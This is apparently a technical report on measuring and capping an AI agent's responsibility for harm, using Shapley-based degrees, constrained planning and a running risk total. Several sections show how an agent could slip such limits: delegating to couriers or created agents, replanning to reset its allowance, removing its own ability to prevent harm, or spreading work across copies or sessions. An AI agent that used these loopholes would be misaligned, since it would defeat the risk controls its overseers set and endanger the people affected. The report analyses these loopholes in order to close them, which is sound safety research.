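In the card games, the researchers treated the opponents as part of the environment, so only the two team members could be responsible for losing. Every framework requires a decision about who counts as an agent, because each starts with a fixed list of agents. For example, Mu and Najib's games have agents numbered from 1 to *n*, and Baier and colleagues calculate shares for *n* given players. No action can add an agent to the list, although a program may start another program to do part of its work.

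One solution is to list the new agent from the beginning but give it no actions until its creator activates it. The modeller then needs to decide in advance how many agents could ever exist. The other is to make the new agent part of the environment. The creator's instructions are then actions with known probabilities of harm.

Suppose agent 1 has to delegate a task to an agent that it creates. With careful instructions, the new agent causes harm 5% of the time, and with vague instructions 30% of the time. As a player, the new agent could always refrain from causing harm. The Shapley-based degrees are:

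| Instructions | Creator's degree (new agent as player) | New agent's degree (as player) | Creator's degree (new agent as environment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Vague | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.25 |

If the new agent is modeled as a player, it bears more than half of the responsibility for the results of vague instructions, even if its creator could have predicted them. The creator also can't be actively responsible for harm that it orders the new agent to do, however reliably the new agent obeys. This is hard to defend for a simple program that can disobey in the model but never does in reality. If the new agent is modeled as part of the environment, the creator's degree of responsibility doubles, but the new agent can't be responsible for anything. That seems wrong for an employee who could have questioned the instructions.

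Treating new agents as players also lets their creator dilute its responsibility. Suppose agent 1 sends the tool to agent 2 through a chain of couriers, each of whom could refuse to pass it on. Every agent in the chain is necessary for the harm, so they all have equal degrees. Giving the tool to many agents at once has a different effect:

| How agent 1 distributes tools | Probability of harm | Agent 1's degree (others as players) | Agent 1's degree (others as chance) |
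|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, directly to agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| One tool, through one courier | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| One tool, through eight couriers | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Ten tools, directly to ten agents | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 |

In the last row, each recipient independently misuses its tool with probability 0.3, and one misuse is enough to cause harm. Agent 1's degree of responsibility is high because it could have prevented every misuse, while each recipient could have prevented only its own.

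With eight couriers, agent 1's degree is a fifth of what it would be if it handed over the tool directly, but the harm is just as likely. Treating the other agents' actions as chance events removes this advantage of using couriers. But if all ten agents in the chain calculated their degrees this way, each would get 0.3, and their degrees would add up to ten times the actual risk.

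## How does an agent plan so as to limit its responsibility?

An agent can treat its responsibility as a limit that a plan must respect, or as a cost to weigh against its other goals. Either way it has to fix the outcome, the horizon and the measure first. With only one agent, Mu and Najib's degree of responsibility is simply the agent's avoidable risk. Let *p*(σ) be the probability of the outcome under strategy σ, and let *p*ₘᵢₙ be the lowest probability that any strategy can achieve. A limit of *b* on the degree then means

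*p*(σ) ≤ *p*ₘᵢₙ + *b*.

The agent looks for the cheapest or most rewarding strategy that satisfies this inequality.

### A limit for one planner

Suppose the delivery truck from the earlier example pays a toll of 10 each time it tries the fast road (one step, blocked half the time), while the slow road (two steps, 90% reliable) is free. The truck has three steps to reach its destination. If it always takes the slow road, it pays nothing and is late with probability 0.1. If it tries the fast road once and then switches to the slow road, it pays 10 and is late with probability 0.05, the lowest achievable. Its degree of responsibility for being late is therefore 0.05 under the first plan and 0 under the second.

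This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which the strategy must also keep some expected quantity within a limit. A planner can solve it by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The variables are the probabilities that the truck will reach each situation and take each action there. Let *f*₃ and *s*₃ be the probabilities that it takes the fast or the slow road with three steps left. Let *f*₂ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that it is back at the depot with two steps left and takes the fast or the slow road, and similarly for *f*₁ and *s*₁. The problem is to minimise

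10 (*f*₃ + *f*₂ + *f*₁)

subject to

*f*₃ + *s*₃ = 1

*f*₂ + *s*₂ = ½ *f*₃

*f*₁ + *s*₁ = ½ *f*₂

0.1 *s*₃ + 0.1 *s*₂ + ½ *f*₁ + *s*₁ ≤ 0.05 + *b*,

where no variable may be negative. The equations describe how the truck gets from one situation to the next, and the inequality is the limit on its responsibility.

For *b* = 0.02, the solution is *f*₃ = 0.6, *s*₃ = 0.4 and *s*₂ = 0.3, with the other variables at zero. Dividing each action's probability by the total for its situation gives the strategy. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states this rule for the general case. The truck should try the fast road first with probability 0.6, and take the slow road if it comes back. It is late with probability 0.07 and pays 6 on average.

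A general model has one variable for each state, action and time step. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the solutions of the flow equations on these variables correspond exactly to the strategies, so a safety limit only adds linear inequalities. The objective can also be the probability of reaching a set of states. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a linear program to maximise this probability while keeping the probability of reaching another set above a threshold.

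The final state must show whether the outcome occurred during the run. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) makes the unsafe state permanent, so any run that becomes unsafe also ends there. If the real system can recover, the modeller adds a yes-or-no variable to the state to record whether the outcome has occurred. The planner can then find *p*ₘᵢₙ by working backwards from the horizon, and solve the linear program with *p*ₘᵢₙ + *b* as the limit.

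### What the baseline changes

Mathematically, a limit on a single agent's responsibility is an ordinary risk limit with *p*ₘᵢₙ added to it. One advantage is that some strategy always satisfies it. No strategy can keep the truck's probability of being late below 0.04, but the safest strategy satisfies every responsibility limit, including zero.

A limit on responsibility has the disadvantage of permitting more risk when conditions get worse. Suppose bad weather reduces the slow road's chance of success to 60%. The truck's best strategy is then to try the fast road up to three times, which makes it late with probability 0.125. A responsibility limit of 0.02 therefore allows it to be late with probability 0.145, although in good weather a 0.1 probability of being late would have broken the same limit. A planner can also limit the total risk by adding another inequality, but then there may again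 be no strategy that satisfies both limits.

Planners also tend to take as much risk as a limit allows. Schmid and colleagues give an example in which a system can do nothing, which costs 0 and always fails, or act, which costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If it must succeed with probability at least 0.25, the strategy with the lowest expected cost is to toss a coin and act only on heads. This strategy fails with probability 0.75, while the lowest achievable probability of failure is 0.5, so the system's degree of responsibility is 0.25, the most that the requirement allows.

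They solve this by counting only the cost of successful runs, since the battery use of a crashed drone hardly matters. Always acting is then as good as tossing the coin, and the system gains nothing by giving up. They also simulated a delivery robot that had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard method sometimes gave up and otherwise took a long, safe route. With the new objective, the average cost of a successful delivery fell from 21.8 to 19.7.

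The truck's strategy satisfies the limit only on average. On 40% of its trips it takes the slow road from the start, and that choice has an avoidable risk of 0.05, above the limit of 0.02. If the truck were not allowed to choose at random, it would have to pay the toll every time.

### Limits when others also plan

With several agents, the strategies that keep one agent within its responsibility limit depend on what the others do. Suppose the second vehicle at the icy junction must keep its degree of responsibility for a crash at or below 0.04. It has to brake at least half the time if the first vehicle always brakes, and at least five times out of six if the first never brakes.

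Because the degrees add up to the avoidable risk, limiting each agent's degree also limits the group's avoidable risk. If both vehicles keep their degrees at or below 0.04, the probability of a crash is at most 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2.

However, an agent may be unable to satisfy its limit even if it does its best. Take the two vehicles that meet on a street and must both swerve left or both swerve right. Suppose that passing on the left is perfectly safe, but passing on the right leads to an accident 10% of the time. If the second vehicle always swerves right, the first should do the same. The first vehicle's degree is then

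½ (0.1 − 0) + ½ (0.1 − 0.1) = 0.05.

The first term is positive because the first vehicle's choice would rule out the safest result even if the second vehicle cooperated. Swerving left would give a degree of 0.45, and no random mixture of the two choices gives less than 0.05. The first vehicle therefore cannot meet a limit of 0.04, whereas a single agent can meet any limit.

Linear programming may not work either, because a limit on responsibility can leave a gap in the set of allowed strategies, and linear constraints can't describe a set with a gap. In matching pennies, suppose the second player tosses a fair coin and the first chooses heads with probability *p*. The first player's degree of responsibility for a mismatch is half the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A limit of 0.1 then requires *p* to be at most 0.2 or at least 0.8.

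### Weighing responsibility against reward

Mu and Najib don't set a limit. Each agent *i* maximises a utility

*uᵢ* = expected payoff − λ*Dᵢ*,

where *Dᵢ* is its degree of responsibility and the weight λ says how much it cares. They look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

At the junction, braking pays 3 to the first vehicle and 1 to the second, and not braking pays 2 and 3. A crash costs them 3 and 1. Simply adding these payoffs, the first vehicle does better by braking even if λ is zero:

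| | First vehicle's payoff if it brakes | First vehicle's payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Second vehicle brakes | 3 − 3 × 0.12 = 2.64 | 2 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2 |
| Second vehicle doesn't brake | 3 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 2 − 3 × 1 = −1 |

Braking also reduces the first vehicle's degree of responsibility to zero, so it always brakes. The second vehicle's expected payoff is then 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 if it brakes and 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 if it doesn't. Not braking earns it an extra 1.92 but gives it a degree of responsibility of 0.08. It therefore brakes only if 0.08λ is greater than 1.92, so λ must exceed 24.

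If the first vehicle never braked, the second would start braking once λ exceeded about 6.7. When λ is between 6.7 and 24, the second vehicle brakes only if the first does not, because braking by the first leaves the second with less risk to be responsible for.

Mu and Najib report a quite different equilibrium for λ = 10. The first vehicle brakes with probability 0.42 and the second with probability 0.625, which makes a crash about 50% likely. According to the calculation above, the first vehicle should always brake and the second never should, so the probability of a crash is 0.2.

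The difference has three causes. The paper's formulas count payoffs only in runs that end in a crash, so the second vehicle receives its reward for not braking only if it crashes. An algebraic mistake in the first vehicle's payoff gives a term of −1.6*x*₁*x*₂ instead of −0.4*x*₁*x*₂, and correcting this mistake alone would make the first vehicle always brake. The degrees also come from the faulty formulas described earlier.

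A weight also makes the degree of responsibility harder to control than a limit does. As λ rises past 24, the second vehicle's degree drops from 0.08 straight to 0. The vehicle could aim for 0.04 only if λ were exactly 24, where it is indifferent between all its strategies. The right λ also depends on the units of payoff, so doubling every payoff would raise the threshold to 48.

### When no equilibrium exists

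To compute equilibria, Mu and Najib use the fact that an agent normally randomises only between actions that give it the same utility. They set these utilities equal and solve the resulting equations, subject to any property that the strategies must satisfy. They prove that this needs only polynomial memory, because the problem reduces to deciding whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

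The method assumes that an agent's utility changes linearly with its probability of choosing each action. Mu and Najib state that this holds whenever the outcome is that the system reaches, or avoids, certain states. It holds at the junction, but matching pennies is a counterexample. Suppose the first player wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they differ, a mismatch counts as the bad outcome, and λ is 1. Both players tossing fair coins satisfies the equations. Each then has an expected payoff of ½ and a degree of responsibility of ¼, for a utility of ¼. But if either player chose heads instead, its expected payoff would still be ½ and its degree of responsibility would fall to 0, because the definition assumes that the other player could have matched a known choice.

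This game has no equilibrium. Each player always does better by choosing a side than by randomising, but once both have chosen, one of them gains by switching. If the coins match, the second player can switch and gain a payoff of 1 while bearing a degree of responsibility of only ½. If they differ, the first player can switch and win. Ordinary games with finitely many players and actions always have an equilibrium in random strategies, but adding responsibility to the utility can remove it.

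In Mu and colleagues' earlier framework, the utility combines payoff with the degrees of active and passive responsibility. For the ball game, where the agents must avoid a collision or a dropped ball, they report an equilibrium based on responsibility alone, in which one agent catches and the other skips. They leave open what to do if no equilibrium has a required property, but suggest changing the rewards or introducing explicit norms.

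### Dividing a team's shortfall

A measure of responsibility is suitable for planning only if an agent that chooses a better strategy gets a lower score. Triantafyllou and colleagues test this condition in their 2021 paper on blame, where a team of agents works for a common reward. The team's shortfall is the best expected reward it could achieve minus the expected reward under its actual strategies. The potential gain of a group within the team is how much the expected reward would rise if that group switched to its best strategies and everyone else kept theirs.

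The paper compares five ways to divide the shortfall:

| Method | An agent's blame | Total never exceeds the shortfall | Total equals the shortfall | A better strategy never raises the agent's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | its potential gain if it alone switched | no | no | yes |
| Shapley value | what it adds to a group's potential gain, averaged over all orders of joining | yes | yes | no |
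| Banzhaf index | what it adds to a group's potential gain, averaged over all groups | no | no | no |
| Max-efficient rationality | set so that total blame is as high as possible without blaming any group for more than its potential gain | yes | no | no |
| Average participation | an equal share, with the other influential members, of each group's potential gain, averaged over all groups | yes | no | partly |

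The paper's own proposal, average participation, passes the last test as long as the new strategy doesn't change which agents have any influence.

Dividing blame by the Shapley value can fail because an agent may receive more blame for choosing a better strategy. Suppose two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. Every other combination earns 0.9. If both agents choose 0, the shortfall is 2. Either agent could have removed it by choosing 2, so each receives a blame of 1. If the first agent chooses 1 while the second still chooses 0, the shortfall falls to 1.1. The second agent can't improve this result by changing its own choice, so the first agent receives all of the blame, and its share rises from 1 to 1.1.

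Triantafyllou and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can simultaneously divide the whole shortfall, treat agents with equal contributions equally, give no blame to agents without influence, and never penalise an agent for improving the team's performance.

Mu and Najib's degree has the same problem, because it is a Shapley value for avoidable risk. Suppose the probability of failure is 1 when the team earns nothing, 0.55 when it earns 0.9, and 0 when it earns 2. The first agent's degree is 0.5 if it chooses 0 and 0.55 if it chooses 1. A limit of 0.5 would permit the choice that makes failure certain and rule out the one that nearly halves the risk. The agent could satisfy the limit by choosing 2, but if that is too burdensome, it may prefer to let the team fail. This can't happen at the junction, where braking more often always lowers a vehicle's own degree.

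The same effect appeared in experiments in a less artificial setting. In a grid world, one agent steered and the other could overrule it for a small penalty. The second agent planned with a model of how often the first would make mistakes. The team did best when this model was correct, so a good measure should have given the second agent the least blame in that case. Marginal contribution and average participation did so, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. An agent minimising its Shapley blame would therefore have had a reason to plan with an incorrect model of its partner.

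In a second experiment, four agents moved through a graph and earned a reward only if enough of them chose the lower level, which none ever did. When one agent would have been enough, marginal contribution assigned each of the four blame for the full shortfall. When at least two had to cooperate, it assigned no blame, since no agent could have improved the result alone. Blame under the Shapley value always added up to exactly the shortfall, while average participation assigned less blame as the task required more coordination.

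Marginal contribution has a practical advantage for planning. An agent that takes the others' strategies as given faces a Markov decision process, so it can limit its marginal contribution with the same linear program that a single agent would use. It can always satisfy the limit, and it never has a reason to prefer a strategy that is worse for the team. On the street where passing on the right is dangerous, the first vehicle's marginal contribution is 0 if it swerves right like the second. In the graph experiment, however, all four agents could satisfy a limit of zero while the team failed every time.

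All five methods are based only on results. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe two drivers who collide at an intersection. One ignored a stop sign but couldn't have avoided the accident. The other obeyed the law but would probably have avoided the accident by speeding. The second driver gets more blame under measures based on results, so a planner that tried to keep such a measure low might decide to speed. The paper recommends using such measures alongside rules and duties.

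### Judging a plan in hindsight

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) combines results and duties in one planner. It adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. If a company produces a beauty product when it could have researched a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives, it will have reason to regret the choice. If it researches the drug and fails, it will have no reason to regret trying, because the risk was worth taking when it decided.

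The planner applies this test to every run that a strategy could produce. A run fails under a moral theory if, by that theory's standards, another strategy could have led to a better result and also had a better expected result beforehand. A strategy's *non-acceptability* is the probability that it produces a failing run, summed over the theories. The planner chooses the strategy with the lowest non-acceptability.

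In the main example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits for a delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, both survive with probability 0.6, but either or both may die. Under a theory that counts deaths, stealing has the better expected outcome, so waiting is open to objection whenever Hal dies. Waiting therefore has a non-acceptability of 0.84. A second theory always forbids stealing, which gives stealing a non-acceptability of 1. If the theories have equal rank, the planner selects waiting. If the theory that counts deaths ranks higher, it overrides the objection to stealing, and the planner selects stealing.

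In a larger version with 286 combinations of state and time, the planner ran in less than a tenth of a second and chose to steal even when the ban on stealing had equal rank. Non-acceptability was 0.109 without the ban and 0.237 with it. It was 0.147 under a rule that allowed stealing with compensation, and Hal then left as much money as he could.

Non-acceptability differs from avoidable risk even when only one outcome matters, as the health adviser's three treatments show (risks of death in brackets):

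| Treatment | Avoidable risk | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| A (55%) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B (30%) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C (10%) | 0 | 0 |

Under both measures, the adviser is not responsible if it prescribes the safest treatment and the patient dies anyway. But if it prescribes anything else, non-acceptability counts every death, including those that the safest treatment would not have prevented. If the safest treatment has a risk of 10%, a treatment with a risk of 10.1% has a non-acceptability of 0.101 but an avoidable risk of only 0.001. Non-acceptability is a poor basis for a limit because it can rise sharply with a tiny departure from the safest choice. But unlike the regret-minimising strategies of Parker and colleagues, it uses probabilities, so an extremely unlikely failure hardly affects it.

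Kolker and colleagues minimise non-acceptability instead of setting a limit on it, so the planner can always return a strategy. They contrast this with an earlier framework that uses linear programming to maximise reward subject to a moral principle, where there may be no strategy that complies with the principle. They also exclude random strategies, partly because they doubt that randomness is acceptable in ethical decisions.

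The planner discards strategies that exceed a cost budget, then minimises non-acceptability among the rest, and uses cost to break ties. Since it compares only the strategies within budget, the budget affects what counts as regrettable. If the delivery truck has only 5 to spend on tolls, it can't plan to try the fast road, so always taking the slow road has a non-acceptability of 0. If its budget is 10, the same strategy has a non-acceptability of 0.1.

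## Does a limit on responsibility hold over a long horizon?

An agent can keep its responsibility low at every step, for every separate outcome and under every plan it adopts, and still make a disaster certain. A cap on the running total of its responsibility does hold over any horizon, but it can greatly reduce what the agent achieves. The examples below were constructed for this report. They apply Mu and Najib's definition, usually to a single agent, whose degree of responsibility is its avoidable risk.

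### Small risks add up

Suppose a delivery robot has to get across a busy road once a day. Using the footbridge is perfectly safe. Crossing between the cars saves a minute but has a 0.001 probability of causing an accident. Each time the robot crosses between the cars, its degree of responsibility for an accident on that crossing is 0.001. If it does this for 1,000 days, its degree for an accident at some point is

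1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A daily limit of 0.001 therefore allows the robot to make an accident more likely than not. To keep the total at 0.01, the daily limit would have to be about 0.00001, and even that would be too lenient for 10,000 days. Any daily limit above zero allows the total to exceed 0.01 if the horizon is long enough.

Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem if the agent keeps replanning. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Planning on a (Risk) Budget*, study vehicles that plan a number of steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then plan again. Suppose the probability of a collision should be at most 0.01 over 1,000 steps, and the vehicle plans 50 steps ahead. Twenty plans carried out in full would cover the whole period, so each plan is allowed a risk of 0.0005. But the vehicle makes a new plan at every step, with a new allowance, and each plan may put its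 entire risk into the first step. The risks of the 1,000 steps then add up to 0.5, fifty times the intended total, and the probability of a collision is about 0.39. Huang and colleagues prove that the total can exceed the target by a factor equal to the number of steps in each plan.

### Limits on separate outcomes

Suppose an agent has to choose between two options. Option A harms exactly one of two people, and a fair coin decides which. Option B harms both people if the coin lands heads and nobody if it lands tails.

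| | Person 1 is harmed | Person 2 is harmed | Someone is harmed | Both are harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability under B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Degree for choosing A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Degree for choosing B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that chooses A has no responsibility for the harm to either person, because each would have faced the same risk under B. But its degree of responsibility for at least one person being harmed is 0.5. If there were 100 people, and A harmed one at random while B harmed everyone with probability 0.01, an agent that chose A would have a degree of responsibility of 0 for harm to each person and 0.99 for at least one person being harmed.

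A limit on responsibility for each day may not hold over a longer period. An agent that separately limits its responsibility for an accident on Monday and for one on Tuesday may still make it certain that an accident happens on at least one of the two days.

This contradicts Proposition 4 of Mu and Najib, which states that an agent's degree for "one outcome or the other" is never more than the sum of its degrees for the two outcomes. Their proof assumes that the minimum of a sum is at most the sum of the minima, but the inequality goes the other way. For example, if a vehicle must swerve into either a person on the left or a person on the right, the lowest probability of hitting each person is 0, but the lowest probability of hitting someone is 1.

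The proof also assumes that if every coalition's worth is lower for one outcome than for another, the agents' Shapley values are lower too. This fails in the example with options A and B. For "someone is harmed", the worth is 1 when the agent keeps to option A and 0.5 when it is free to choose. The worths for the two separate harms add up to 1 in both cases, so the worth for "someone is harmed" is never higher than their sum. But the Shapley value depends on the difference between the two cases, which is 0.5 for "someone is harmed" and 0 for the sum.

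According to Proposition 5, the degrees add up exactly if the two outcomes can't happen together and it isn't certain that one of them will happen. Suppose the vehicle can also brake, in which case it hits the person on the left with probability 0.25, the person on the right with probability 0.25, and nobody otherwise. Braking is the safest choice overall, so its degree for hitting someone is 0, but its degree for each person is 0.25 because swerving away from that person would have been safer for them. No strategy, random or not, keeps the degrees for both people at or below 0.2, so separate limits can be too strict as well as too lenient.

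One solution is to set a single limit on the combined outcome, such as "someone is harmed". Another is to count the expected number of people harmed. For a single agent, the avoidable part of this number is never more than the sum of the separate degrees, so limiting each degree also limits the avoidable part of the total. Under this measure A and B are equally good, since each harms one person on average. But someone who is especially worried about everyone being harmed would still prefer A.

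### Longer horizons

Suppose that a disaster has a 10% chance of happening at each step even if the agent does its best, and that the agent causes it immediately. The agent's degree of responsibility depends on the horizon:

| Horizon | Lowest achievable probability | Agent's degree | Disaster-free steps lost, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 steps | 0.651 | 0.349 | 5.9 |
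| 50 steps | 0.995 | 0.005 | 9.0 |

The agent did the same thing in every row. It has almost no responsibility for a disaster within 50 steps because one would almost certainly have happened anyway.

This is a counterexample to Mu and Najib's Proposition 6, which states that an agent's degree can't fall when the outcome becomes more inclusive, as long as the new outcome is avoidable. The proposition applies here because a disaster within one step is also a disaster within 50, and there is a small chance of avoiding both. The proof contains the same mistake about Shapley values. Extending the horizon leaves the actual probability at 1 but raises the lowest achievable probability, so the difference shrinks. Mu and Najib illustrate the proposition with the icy junction, where the horizon makes no difference.

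A degree of 0.005 correctly measures how much the agent changed the chance of a disaster within 50 steps, but not how much sooner the disaster happened because of the agent's action. The last column of the table gives this loss in steps, and it grows with the horizon.

A short horizon can also hide fault. If the horizon is ten steps, an agent has no responsibility for harm it has arranged to happen at step eleven.

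### Escaping responsibility by giving up power

A robot is collecting spare parts from a closed bridge that has ten bolts. Each bolt it removes adds 0.1 to the probability that the bridge will collapse after reopening, and the robot can't put the bolts back. It must keep its degree of responsibility at or below 0.1, but it measures this from the current state each time it makes a new plan.

The robot first plans to remove one bolt, which raises the probability of a collapse from 0 to 0.1. The limit allows this. When the robot then makes a new plan, the lowest collapse probability it can achieve is 0.1, so removing another bolt again gives it a degree of responsibility of only 0.1. After ten such plans, all the bolts are gone and a collapse is certain. Every plan satisfied the limit when the robot adopted it, and the robot's degree of responsibility is 0 when measured from the final state,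 although it is 1 when measured from the beginning.

An agent can therefore reduce its responsibility by destroying its own ability to prevent harm. The strategic backward responsibility of Baier and colleagues avoids this because it depends on every earlier state of the run. The robot could have ruled out a collapse before removing any bolts, so it is responsible if the bridge collapses. But under this definition the agent must have been able to prevent the harm with certainty, so the robot would not be responsible if even the intact bridge had a tiny chance of collapsing.

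Giving up power isn't always objectionable. A driver who hands control to an automatic brake that works just as well has less power afterwards, but hasn't made anyone less safe. A good measure should count a loss of power only when it makes someone less safe.

### When a plan stops looking optimal

The bridge robot should apparently make one plan at the start and measure everything from there, but a limit fixed at the start can lead to odd choices later. Researchers call a planning rule *time-consistent* if a plan that was optimal at the start is still optimal, by the same standard, at every later point the agent might reach.

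Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example by Moshe Haviv in which a constrained Markov decision process lacks this property. With probability one half, the system moves to a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise the agent chooses between a cautious option that earns 10 per step and a bold one that earns 20 but spends 10% of the time in bad states. The share of time spent in bad states, averaged over both possibilities, must be at most 12.5%. The bold option would bring it to 15%, so the agent has to plan on the cautious one. But if the agent had started at the point of choice, it could have chosen the bold option, because 10% is below the limit, so when it reaches that point it has a reason to abandon its plan.

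Chong and colleagues show that the original plan is optimal for a stricter limit. The possibility of entering the bad region has already used up part of the allowance, so only 5% is left when the agent chooses. But by then the agent knows it has avoided that region, and it seems strange to restrict its choice because of something that can no longer happen.

The leftover allowance can also be far too large. In another of their examples, a person must limit the overall chance of going broke before retirement and has a very small chance of winning the lottery. If they win, the optimal plan is to squander the money. This raises their risk of going broke, but winning is so unlikely that the overall chance barely changes. A responsibility limit that applies only on average has the same weakness, because it lets an agent act recklessly in unlikely situations.

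An average limit can also fail in situations that are quite likely. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a process with an average cost limit of *B*. Half the time, the agent incurs a cost of *B* through no choice of its own. It then chooses whether to incur another *B*. If it chooses to half the time, it satisfies the limit, but a quarter of its runs cost 2*B*.

Later papers look for limits that stay consistent over time. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) explains that the best decision rule generally depends on the starting state and the original limit, so the agent can't simply reapply the same limit later. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) instead calculates a "risk-to-go" for the rest of the run and uses it to resolve Haviv's example.

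Haviv suggested requiring every run to satisfy the limit. In his example no strategy can do this, because the bad region is already over the limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to what the agent's decisions can influence. This principle is also natural for responsibility, and it suggests counting each avoidable increase in risk against the agent when it makes the choice that causes it.

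### A running total

Let *m*(*s*) be the lowest probability of the outcome that the agent can still achieve from state *s*. The state must include the number of steps left and whether the outcome has already occurred. When the agent takes action *a*, charge it the expected increase in *m*:

*c*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *m*(*s*′) − *m*(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. The charge is never negative, and the safest action always costs 0, because *m*(*s*) is by definition the lowest value that the sum can take.

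Only the agent's choices add to its responsibility. If the delivery robot crosses between the cars, its responsibility increases by 0.001 whether or not it causes an accident. If a storm removes a bolt from the bridge, *m* rises but the robot's responsibility stays the same.

To see what the charges add up to, average them over all the runs that a strategy σ could produce. At each step, the average charge equals the average change in *m*. When the changes are added up, every intermediate value of *m* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the final and initial values remain. At the end, *m* is 1 if the outcome has occurred and 0 if it hasn't, so its average is the probability of the outcome, *p*(σ). At the start it is *p*ₘᵢₙ, the lowest achievable probability. Therefore

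average total charge = *p*(σ) − *p*ₘᵢₙ.

This is exactly the avoidable risk. If the agent's total charge is at most *B* in every run, the average is also at most *B*, and so is its degree of responsibility, regardless of the number of steps.

We can check this with the delivery truck. The lowest achievable probability of being late, *m*, is 0.05 at the start, 0.1 if the truck is back at the depot with two steps left, and 0.5 with one step left. Suppose the truck always tries the fast road. The first attempt leaves the expected value of *m* unchanged. Half the time the truck has to make a second attempt, which raises the expected value from 0.1 to 0.25, an increase of 0.15. A third attempt adds nothing, because the slow road would then be too slow. The average total increase is 0.075, which is the truck's probability of being late, 0.125, minus the unavoidable 0.05.

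The bound also holds for runs that never end. In that case *m*(*s*) is the lowest probability that the outcome ever occurs. After any number of steps, the probability that it has already occurred is at most the average of *m*, because *m* is 1 in runs where it has occurred and at least 0 in the others. That average is at most *p*ₘᵢₙ + *B*.

In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, the underlying equation is called the performance difference lemma. It works for any quantity that adds up over a run, so the agent could also limit how many disaster-free steps it loses. This matters because the running total doesn't solve the problem of long horizons. If a disaster is nearly certain within 50 steps, *m* is already close to 1, and causing one immediately adds almost nothing to the total.

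The cap does solve the other problems. Each bolt adds 0.1 to the bridge robot's total, and making a new plan doesn't reset that total. Reckless behaviour counts as much after an unlikely lottery win as after a likely one. The rule is also time-consistent as long as the agent remembers how much of the cap is left, because any plan that satisfies the cap at the start also satisfies what remains of it later.

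### Similar methods

In the responsibility literature, Hiller and colleagues come close to this idea. They also assign each decision a value based on how much it raises the probability of the outcome, then combine the values along a run. They use the result to judge groups after the event, not to limit a plan.

Researchers who study safe planning already use risk budgets, but the term has more than one meaning. In *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022), a risk budget is a fixed limit on the probability of failure at any point up to the horizon. Huang and colleagues use a budget that changes as a vehicle moves. Before each step, the planner looks for a route whose risk, including the risk of an emergency stop, fits within the remaining budget. If no route fits, the vehicle makes the emergency stop. Otherwise, the planner chooses an action and subtracts its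 risk from the budget. Huang and colleagues prove that this keeps the probability of a collision within the intended bound, and they ran the algorithm in simulations and on a real truck.

Their budget counts unavoidable risk as well as avoidable risk, so a vehicle on a dangerous road could use it up while driving as safely as possible. They solve this by treating a stationary vehicle as safe, even if something runs into it. When a budget counts only avoidable risk, the agent always has at least one permitted action, because the safest action uses none of the budget.

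In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) present an algorithm that protects an agent while it learns. It compares each proposed action with a backup strategy, which takes over if the action is riskier by more than a set threshold. They prove that the agent ends up about as safe as the backup. Because the threshold applies to each action separately, it can't replace a cap on the total increase in risk. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the backup, whereas *m* is based on the safest strategy available.

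The closest published method is probably in Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which applies ideas from insurance to AI agents that can send emails, make payments or change databases. Before each action, the system estimates a charge, which is the difference between the action's predicted loss and that of a safe default fixed in advance, such as saving an email as a draft. The system allows the action only if a cautious estimate of the charge fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the default or asks a person. Chen proves that if the estimates are reliable, the true charges stay within the initial budget with high probability.

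The default must be fixed beforehand because the operator could otherwise choose a dangerous one to make the agent's actions look good. The baseline *m* is harder to manipulate but also harder to calculate, since it requires the best possible strategy for the rest of the run. Chen's theorem limits the sum of the charges, not the probability of a particular outcome.

Chen also considers whether an agent could save money by splitting a large action into small ones. If the charge depends only on the agent's total exposure, ten payments of $100 incur the same charge as one payment of $1,000. But this holds only within a single account, so an agent may still avoid the full charge by opening a new session or acting through another agent. The running total has the same weakness. If the delivery robot had a cap of 0.01 and could pass its work to 100 copies, each with the same cap, the copies could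 create avoidable risks that add up to 1. Agents under common control would therefore have to share a budget.

### The price of a cap

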